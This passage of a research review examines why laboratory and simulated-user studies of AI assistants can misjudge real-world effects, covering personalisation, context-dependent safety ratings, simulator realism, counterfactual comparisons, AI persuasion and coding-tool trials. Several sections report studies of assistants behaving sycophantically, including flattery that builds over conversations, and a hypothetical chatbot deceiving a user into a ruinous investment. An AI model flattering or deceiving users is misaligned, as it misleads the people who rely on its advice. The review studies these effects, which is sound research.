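Profile came closest on the recommendation questions, though it tended to produce more variety than real accounts did. Matching the amount of variety is also a fairly weak test, because invented people could get as many different recommendations as real users do without getting the same ones.

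The simulated profiles also changed scores on a standard knowledge benchmark. Across ten simulated users, one model's score could vary by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking, though this would happen only if it affected some models more than others.

The study used real users' accounts, but the researchers supplied the prompts. Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, because a consumer app can differ from the bare model in other ways, such as the developer's hidden instructions. Still, the study shows that sending real messages to a model with no history can give a misleading picture of what users see, even if the messages are a perfect sample.

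### The same advice for different users

Whether an assistant's answer is safe depends on who asked. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests eating slightly less and exercising more. This advice is harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

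They based their questions about health and money on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another language model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either with or without a description of the user. GPT-5's health advice scored as follows:

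| What the rater knew | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5.4 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.5 |
| High-vulnerability user | 3.0 |

The scores for the other models and for financial advice were similar. The rating without context might be right on average. If 80% of users had low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high, the weighted average for GPT-5 would be 0.80 × 5.4 + 0.15 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 3.0, or about 5.1. A developer who looked only at that average would miss that the advice was least safe for highly vulnerable users.

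Real users often mention some of their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to the question. For highly vulnerable users, this raised the score from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without context. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to share produced similar results, because the two lists largely overlapped.

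Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against expert judgement. A language model may lower its score because a profile sounds alarming, whether or not the advice is bad for that person. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of harm.

### How simulated users differ from people

The most detailed comparisons come from customer service. On τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The table shows how often users' messages had certain features.

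| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. They were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. All this makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers' ratings were also too generous. One model, GPT-5.1, rated the agent as far more human-like than people did and gave a higher rating for interest in using it again.

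More capable models were not reliably more realistic when simulating customers. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling the simulator how people behave brought some features closer to human behaviour, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

Tests with simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

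Part of the first gap may be due to chance, because a task can fail five times in a row through bad luck and then go better with any user, simulated or real. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The two kinds of error largely cancelled out in the average success rate over the six levels, which was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with people. A researcher who checked only that average would have thought the simulation fairly accurate, although the typical error at a given level was about 15 points.

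The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. The agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks also depended on which model simulated the user. It was 67.0% with one model and 75.9% with another.

In customer service tests, the task determines what the user wants. Simulators can go wrong in more ways when they choose the subject themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four assistants, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on a description of their background and values. The simulated users favoured well-worn policy topics such as universal basic income and work-life balance. Only the real participants raised subjects such as abortion, immigration to the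 UK and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Conversations about emotional well-being varied the most among people, but the simulated ones were all much alike.

Researchers who let a simulator choose the subject are sampling from what a language model tends to bring up, not from what users bring up. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their range of behaviour and that of real users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), people's results differed greatly from those of a GPT-4o simulation, partly because people often settled for text that was good enough.

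Simulated users can also change the assistant's behaviour. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the assistants were more sycophantic and more opinionated with simulated users than with people. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but it tended to become less flattering when a simulated user did the same. A test that used simulated users like these could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

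### Ranking assistants and measuring effects

Despite these differences, simulated users can rank assistants well. In *PRISM-X*, they put the four assistants in the same order as people did, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individual preferences, picking a person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

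Both results are possible because some errors cancel out in an average. The simulated users ranked the first assistant on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so no assistant benefited. Small differences are harder to get right. When the simulator judged transcripts of the real participants' conversations, it reversed the order of the top two assistants, which people had rated almost equally.

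*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough success so far. The researchers built simulated participants for testing AI systems that conduct research interviews. Each one had 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share private information. The researchers also ran 15 studies with 450 real participants, using five AI interviewers on three topics. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86.

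Most of the 12 measures describe the transcript, for example how many leading questions the interviewer asked. The two that describe how participants felt had the lowest correlations, 0.60 for comfort and 0.67 for overall experience, and the simulation underestimated both. Real participants who felt uncomfortable often mentioned it only in the survey afterwards, while simulated ones said so during the interview, which prompted the interviewer to move on. These weaker results matter for human-interaction studies, which mostly measure effects on people rather than what the assistant says. Ivey and colleagues also used surveys of their human participants to set the simulated participants' mix of traits, so simulating a new population would require data from real people first.

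Even with correlations this high, a simulation can get the size of an effect wrong. Suppose three assistants mislead 2%, 4% and 6% of their users, and a simulation estimates 20%, 40% and 60%. The correlation is perfect, so a developer could safely use the simulation to pick the best assistant, but a regulator using it to judge whether any of them was safe enough would be relying on rates ten times too high.

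In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models in place of people to repeat an experiment in which participants read the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The original study reported how often people relied on the AI in 15 conditions, which combined five subjects with three levels of expressed certainty. The rates from one simulator, Qwen 72B, put the conditions in a similar order to the human rates, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but differed from them by 31 percentage points on average.

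That correlation is less impressive than it looks because the order depends mostly on how certain the answer sounds. Giving all five subjects the human average for each level of certainty produces a correlation of 0.94. Wang and Hu found that the simulator's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 19.6 points on average. Assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6. They tested only older open models, and newer ones may do better.

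Simulations also overestimated the size of human effects in two other projects, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Both projects compared simulated and human results across sets of studies, and the correlations were about 0.85 and 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise: using simulators for broad comparisons of assistants and having people do a smaller set of tasks. How much the simulations add depends on how well they predict which situations go well or badly for people. A researcher with simulated results for thousands of situations and human results for a random 50 of them can use the 50 to correct the simulated average. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and human results across situations, the variance of the corrected estimate is about (1 − ρ²) times that of an estimate based on the 50 human results alone.

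| Correlation across situations (ρ) | The 50 situations are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 52 |

The relevant correlation here is between simulated and real results across situations, and it can be low even when the simulation ranks assistants almost perfectly. In the ten medical scenarios, this correlation was close to zero for naming conditions, so simulated patients would have added almost nothing to the results from people.

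## Who turns to an assistant, how often, and what it replaces

Suppose that researchers have drawn a perfect sample of conversations and measured, with real users, how each one affected the person who had it. They still couldn't say what the assistant does to a whole population. That also depends on who chooses to talk to it, how often they do so, and what they would have done otherwise. For a group of similar people, these combine roughly as follows:

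Average effect on the group ≈ share who use the assistant × conversations per user × (outcome after a conversation − outcome after what it replaced)

Most experiments estimate only the difference in brackets, and the researchers choose what to subtract. Each group also needs its own calculation, because the assistant may affect its heaviest users most. Under the formula, ten conversations have ten times the effect of one, but in practice effects can fade or build up.

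Whether a chat with an assistant helps or harms someone can depend on what it replaced. Suppose that an evening chat leaves a lonely person feeling 2 points better than an evening alone, and that a call with a friend leaves them feeling 6 points better. If 80% of chats replace an evening alone and 20% replace the call, the average effect of a chat is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (2 − 6) = +0.8 points. If half of them replace the call, it is −1 point. The chats do harm on average once more than a third of them replace the call, but an experiment that compared them only with an evening alone would show a 2-point benefit regardless of that share.

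### Compared with what

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues that anyone who wants to know how chatbots affect society has to compare them with what people would otherwise be doing. The same chatbot can look harmful against one alternative and helpful against another. Tappin says this point isn't new, but that researchers, journalists and regulators keep losing sight of it.

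He starts with the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, which compared a flattering assistant with one told to condemn the user. Without the flattering assistant, few people who had quarreled with someone would consult one that condemns them. Many would talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side as readily as the flattering assistant does. The human advisers in the same paper's audit were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, not spouses or friends.

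His second case is Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment. In a four-week trial, people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more with Therabot than people on a waiting list for it. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, because it is stressful to know that help exists and not get it. Therabot might have looked much less impressive against a human therapist or a support group. But therapists are scarce, and some patients would otherwise wait months for help. The trial may be a fair guide only for those patients.

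The evidence on factual knowledge is more varied because researchers compared chatbots with different alternatives. In two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. A later UK study found the same pattern with more topics and newer chatbots. Comparisons with texts by expert bodies such as the World Health Organization gave mixed results, and in some experiments chatbot users ended up less well informed than people who read the texts. Tappin points out that most of this work used versions of ChatGPT that are now a year or two old. Chatbots that search the web may do better against expert texts, though he knew of no experiments that had tested this.

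A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant has good reason to ignore what users would do without it. Suppose users end up at a with one version, b with the other and c with neither. The versions' effects are a − c and b − c, which differ by a − b whatever c is. Developers also control how the assistant replies, but not whether its users have sympathetic friends. If they could easily release a less flattering version that serves people better, pointing out that the current one is better than brooding alone is a weak defence. Tappin accepts that comparing versions is sound for its own purpose. He calls the *Science* study well designed and says that no comparison is intrinsically more correct than another.

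When an experiment compares two versions of an assistant, the effect of what people would otherwise have done cancels out only if they use both versions equally often and in place of the same things. Suppose that a conversation with a neutral assistant leaves people 1 point worse off than what they would otherwise have done, and one with a flattering assistant leaves them 2 points worse off. An experiment with one conversation each would find a difference of 1 point. But if people talk to the neutral assistant once a week and to the flattering one three times, the weekly effects are −1 and −6. This could plausibly happen, because more than half of the people who tried three assistants in the blind comparison described earlier chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer therefore needs to let people use each version as much as they like, for long enough to see whether one replaces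 more of their other activities.

### A decision they "would not have otherwise taken"

European law also requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

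Tappin writes that neither the Act nor the official guidance specifies what "otherwise" means. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do hint at answers, but different ones. A passage on manipulation refers to decisions people would not normally have made without the manipulative techniques, which suggests comparing with the same assistant minus the technique. A passage on deception refers to behaviour that would not have happened without the interaction or the deceptive content, which could mean comparing with no conversation.

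Comparing a deceptive chatbot with an honest one can lead to the opposite verdict from comparing it with no chatbot. Suppose a chatbot deceives someone into a ruinous investment that they would have made without it, on a tip from an online forum, but that an honest version would have talked them out of. The deception caused the loss compared with the honest version, but changed nothing compared with no chatbot. The guidelines make this somewhat easier for regulators, who need to show only that a technique is likely to have such an effect on an average member of the group it targets. Regulators still need to decide what to compare the technique with, and Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026 that had settled which comparison to use.

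### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen first-year student. Another texted "Sam", a companion chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third group wrote one sentence in a journal each day.

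Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journaling groups. The chatbot improved people's mood more than journaling did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it, and students gave less of it to the chatbot.

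In the trial, the chatbot was worse for students than a fellow student and about as good as a diary, so whether it is bad for a student depends on which of them it replaces. The trial did not find that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", as The Star's headline claimed, and UBC explicitly warns against that reading in its summary. The researchers arranged the student pairings, and few students would otherwise have texted a stranger every day. The comparison with a fellow student is therefore most useful to a university deciding whether to offer new students a chatbot or a texting partner.

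The human partners also had an advantage, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial is weak evidence about people who are. A third of those in the human group swapped contact details at the end, a benefit that a two-week measure of loneliness would mostly miss.

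*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) made a wider range of comparisons. Tappin describes one experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the AI model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after either kind of conversation and did not fall after the other two activities. He considers the study distinctly imperfect, partly because the researchers dropped participants based on answers they gave after the conversations, which can bias the results. The study did not include a comparison with time spent with friends or family.

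A French trial comes closest to the comparison Tappin wants. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

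*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the analysis plan written before the trial, proposed that AI might help people cope and so strengthen their relationships, or might replace some of their contact with others. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second possibility. However, the plan also allowed for rumination, in which talking about problems every day makes people dwell on them, and someone who feels worse for that reason may also stay at home. The trial was large enough to detect differences of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small.

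Differences in comparison groups can't explain every disagreement between studies. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which one group talked to GPT-4 each day and the other carried on as normal, much as in the French trial. Those who talked to GPT-4 reported less loneliness on most days. The French participants continued for four times as long and were told to talk about personal matters. Either difference could explain why the results point in opposite directions, and so could the flaws in the earlier study.

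### Who starts the conversation

The French researchers measured how people respond to daily conversations they were asked to have. People who start such conversations on their own may respond differently. Suppose a companion chatbot makes the most isolated 10% of people 3 points better off and everyone else 1 point worse off. A trial that had everyone use it would correctly find an average effect of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 points. But if only the isolated people chose to use it, the average effect on the population would be +0.3 points, so the trial's result would have the wrong sign for voluntary use.

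Loneliness may affect who turns to a chatbot. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots later, and those who did tended to become lonelier. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers on the student trial, told 404 Media that the pattern suggests a feedback loop, but warned that something else in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

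If lonely people seek out chatbots, studies of typical adults or students may overstate or understate the harm to them. Very isolated people have less human contact to lose, and the researchers on the student trial think AI companions could be valuable to some of them, such as elderly people. But isolated people may also talk to a chatbot far more often, so even a small harm per conversation could add up. The evidence on selection is a little more reassuring for advice on decisions, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not tend to ask for help on the tasks where the chatbot polarised them.

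### Reach and persuasion

Political campaigns have always faced this problem, because a message can't persuade people who never see it. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, Tappin argues that researchers concentrate on how convincing a message is and neglect how many people it reaches. Reach varies far more. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An invented example shows how much this matters:

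| Message | Effect on each person it reaches | People it reaches | Average effect on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long chat with a persuasive AI | 10 points | 1% | 0.1 points |
| A short video advert | 1 point | 30% | 0.3 points |

The chat is ten times as persuasive as the advert but has a third of the impact. It would need to reach 3% of people to match the advert's impact, which may be difficult because far fewer people will spend ten minutes discussing politics with an AI assistant than will watch a 30-second advert.

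The effect on each person can be large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants hold text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader, mostly about one of ten policy positions. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. AI was more persuasive than every human group, though the margin varied by group.

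| Alternative to the AI conversation | AI's advantage on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| An unrelated chat | About 13 points |
| A random layperson | 8.2 points |
| A professional canvasser | 5.9 points |
| An elite debater | 4.6 points |
| An elite debater after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 points |

A campaign would therefore gain about 6 points per conversation by using AI to replace canvassers who text voters, and about 13 by using it to reach people nobody else would have contacted. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

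When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A campaign that talked to voters long before an election would have to talk to them again, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

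Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues are cautious about how many people AI persuasion would reach. Their participants had chosen to take part in paid surveys, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, a length they say would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Online platforms also restrict who can contact their users. The researchers conclude that estimating an effect on society from an effect per conversation requires knowing how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have encountered none.

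Other researchers share these doubts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a political message from accepting it, and found in May 2025 that campaigns could scale up their traditional methods much more easily than chatbot conversations. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep seeing little political news no matter how widely they use AI.

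These arguments are strongest for a chatbot that a campaign has to bring to voters, and weaker for the general-purpose assistants that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, sometimes about politics. If such an assistant had a slight political slant, its effect per conversation might be closer to the advert's in the table than to the persuasive chatbot's, but so might its reach.

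### Finding out what assistants replace

Researchers who study social media have faced the same question for years, and Tappin suggests borrowing their methods, each of which gives only part of the answer.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What people say they use an assistant for, and whom or what they would otherwise have consulted | Actual behaviour, since people misremember and predict themselves badly |
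| Trace data (records of clicks and app use) | Which websites and apps people use less | Everything offline, including conversations with friends |
| Diaries, and questions at random moments of the day | How people spend their time and with whom | What the same people would have done without the assistant |
| Abstinence experiments, in which some people give up the assistant for a while | What people do when they can't use it | Alternatives that have already disappeared |
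| Experiments that assign extra use, as in France | Which activities shrink as use grows | The choices of people who take up the assistant unprompted |

So far, the evidence comes mainly from surveys and trace data. For example, people click through to source websites less often when a search engine shows them an AI summary. This is good evidence that the summaries replace some website visits, but it doesn't show whether readers are better or worse informed as a result. In surveys, some people say they would discuss serious personal matters with an AI instead of someone they know. They may not do so, and those who do may have had nobody suitable to talk to.

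Researchers could use a phone to question people at random moments, much as Brunswik did in 1944 with a student whom an experimenter followed around. This would give them a representative sample of the moments when people use an assistant, along with their mood and company at the time. To learn what the assistant replaced, they could add a short abstinence experiment in which volunteers let an app block their assistant on randomly chosen days. The researchers would then compare how the volunteers spent blocked and unblocked days.

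One-day blocks would work better for some uses than for others. Someone who needs a recipe tonight will look it up elsewhere, but someone who wants to talk about their marriage may wait until tomorrow. Longer blocks would reduce this problem but might deter the people who rely on the assistant most from taking part. Even a long block can't recreate conditions before chatbots because, as Tappin points out, the friend you would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot too.

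## Direct comparisons of laboratory and field results

The most direct way to check whether a laboratory result holds in ordinary life is to study the same effect in both settings. Researchers have done this hundreds of times in psychology, and a few times in economics and political science. They have done it much less for AI assistants, so the older comparisons are the best available guide to how often laboratory results fail to hold in ordinary life.

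Laboratory and field results agree in direction if both show a benefit or both show harm. They agree in ranking if whatever worked best in the laboratory also worked best in the field, and in size if the effects are about equally large. As with simulated users, agreement in ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between assistants, but not for a regulator who needs to know the size of the effect.

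### How psychology's laboratories have done

In 1999, Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, using 21 meta-analyses (studies that pool results from many others). The two sets of effects correlated at 0.73, and the researchers concluded that laboratory research had produced "truth, not triviality". *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Some of these compared less realistic conditions with more realistic ones, such as forgiving an imagined wrong and forgiving a real one. With one outlier removed, the correlation was 0.71.

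This is reassuring about the ranking of effects but less so about their size. Mitchell expressed every effect as a correlation, and the average was 0.17 both in the laboratory and in the field. The differences between paired laboratory and field results mostly cancelled out, averaging 0.01, but their standard deviation was 0.18. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, the laboratory result differed from the field result by more than the size of an average effect in about a third of pairs.

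The effect changed direction between the laboratory and the field in 30 of 215 comparisons (14%). Reversals were much more common in social psychology (21 of 80 effects) than in work psychology (2 of 71). The correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.89 in work psychology and 0.53 in social psychology. Excluding work psychology lowered the overall correlation to 0.55.

In *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the study, Mitchell suggests a reason for the difference between work and social psychology that fits Brunswik's views. Work psychologists often try to "bring the field into the lab", while social psychologists try to produce the same feelings with different materials. But work psychologists also studied larger effects, which reversed less often in the field. Mitchell found that 22.7% of small laboratory effects reversed,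 compared with 6.1% of medium ones and 2.6% of large ones. This is partly because a small change is enough to flip the sign of an effect close to zero.

One topic in the 1999 comparison, ingratiation, is close to sycophancy. People who ingratiated themselves with somebody, for example through flattery, got evaluations that were 0.38 standard deviations better in university studies but 0.07 standard deviations worse in the field.

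Many of the effects of AI assistants on people's social lives are small by these standards. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy changed people's satisfaction with their social interactions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Mitchell's figures suggest that an effect of this size has perhaps a one in five chance of being in the opposite direction in the field. The risk may be higher here, because Mitchell compared averages over many studies and the sycophancy finding is a single exploratory result.

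*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, a later comparison of 203 pairs of pooled effects, found weaker agreement between laboratory and field results even in work psychology. The average correlation was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field, and the rankings of effects matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.61. Effect sizes were more similar when researchers measured attitudes, as most experiments on AI persuasion do.

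### Nudges and unpublished results

Two sets of studies can differ in their results for reasons other than the situations they used. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. One set came from academic journals, and the other contained every eligible trial by two "nudge units" that run such schemes for American governments. The comparison is between researchers' trials and government ones, not between laboratory and field.

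| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | About 505,000 | Over 23 million |
| Typical (median) number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The average effect of nudges was about six times as large in trials run by academic researchers as in trials run by officials. The main reason seems to be that researchers rarely published failures. The journals published more than four times as many trials that just reached statistical significance as trials that just missed it.

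Small samples make this worse. The typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points. Its estimate had to be at least 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could therefore reach significance only if the estimate was, by chance, about three times the true effect.

In a 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos calculated that selective publication could account for the whole gap. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of it to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. On that estimate, selective publication accounts for about 5 of the 7.3 points, and only about 2 points reflect a real difference in what the two groups did.

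The same could happen with AI assistants. If laboratory experiments on a chatbot's harms have few participants, and journals prefer alarming results, the harms will seem smaller in the field even if the laboratory situations were perfectly representative. Large experiments with plans published in advance are less prone to this problem.

### Scenarios checked against real decisions

Many experiments on AI advice ask people what they would do in a described situation. Two studies outside AI research compared such answers with what people actually did and reached nearly opposite results.

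Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet about each applicant and voted by secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) surveyed 1,979 citizens of these municipalities more than ten years later. Respondents judged invented applicants described by the same seven features as in the leaflets, including age, education and country of origin.

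An applicant's country of origin mattered most in the real votes. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. In the most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, the difference was almost the same. Across 21 such effects, the survey estimates were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at worst. But this version implied that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, whereas they had actually rejected 37%.

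Resembling the leaflet more closely did not make the survey more accurate. The version most like it, a short paragraph about one applicant, showed no significant effect of origin. Among people who saw that version, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw the side-by-side table. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people take the task more seriously. The choice of participants also mattered. When students and staff at a Zurich university took a version of the survey, they imposed no penalty on Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and the worst estimate was off by 28 points.

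The survey combined the applicants' features at random, which Brunswik warned against, but still estimated the effect of each feature well. His warning may matter less when people judge a short list of facts, as the Swiss voters did, and have no reason to look for other cues.

German employers were much harder to predict. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to take a survey, and 480 of them each judged eight nearly identical applicants.

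| | Real vacancies | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited to the next stage | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having dropped out of college | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5 points |

The Swiss survey got the effects right but the overall rate wrong, while the German one got the overall rate nearly right but both effects wrong. Even if employers hid their prejudice in the German survey, that would not explain the result for college dropouts, because dropping out isn't a sensitive subject. The survey results also matched the field results no better when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who seemed least concerned about making a good impression, or only at those who spent longest on the survey.

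They speculate that surveys are better at predicting decisions that place little burden on the person making them. Interviewing an applicant takes up an employer's time, whereas voting on a stranger's citizenship places very little burden on the voter. If they are right, scenario experiments should be better at predicting whether people will sign a petition when an assistant suggests it than whether they will apologise to a sister when an assistant suggests it.

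### Coding tools

Researchers have asked roughly the same question in more settings for programming than for any other use of AI. In an early experiment, published in 2023, 95 developers had to build a simple web server, some with access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code as people typed. Those with Copilot needed 55.8% less time, which *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports as a gain of 55.8%. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that the researchers who measured this worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot.

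Later trials tested Copilot among 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at three companies and found that it raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *Vibe Coding* describes this as roughly half the earlier effect, but the earlier figure of 55.8% was a reduction in the time taken. Someone who saves that much time on every task can complete 126% more of them, so the gain in the field was only about a fifth of what the experiment would have implied for a whole job.

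Copilot may have worked just as well at the companies, but developers there also attend meetings, read other people's code and wait for approval. If work like the web server took up 37% of their time, and Copilot saved 55.8% of that time and none of the rest, output would rise by 26%. Both results could then be correct, and the mistake would be to treat one convenient task as a sample of the whole job. The studies also differed in other ways. Some developers at the companies may have ignored the tool, and the researchers there counted finished tasks instead of minutes.

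The effect also varied by workplace. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that access to Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

The research organisation METR came closer to Brunswik's method by having developers supply the situations. In early 2025 it asked experienced developers to list tasks they already intended to do on their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial had only 16 developers, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft.

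The effect had reversed, but the studies differed in more than the task. These developers knew their projects well, and the company trials had found the largest gains among less experienced people. The tools were also different. To separate the causes, researchers could have had the same experts build the web server with the tools they used on their own projects. If AI had sped them up on that task despite slowing them down on their own projects, the choice of task would have explained the reversal.

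### When participants choose which situations to leave out

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

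METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

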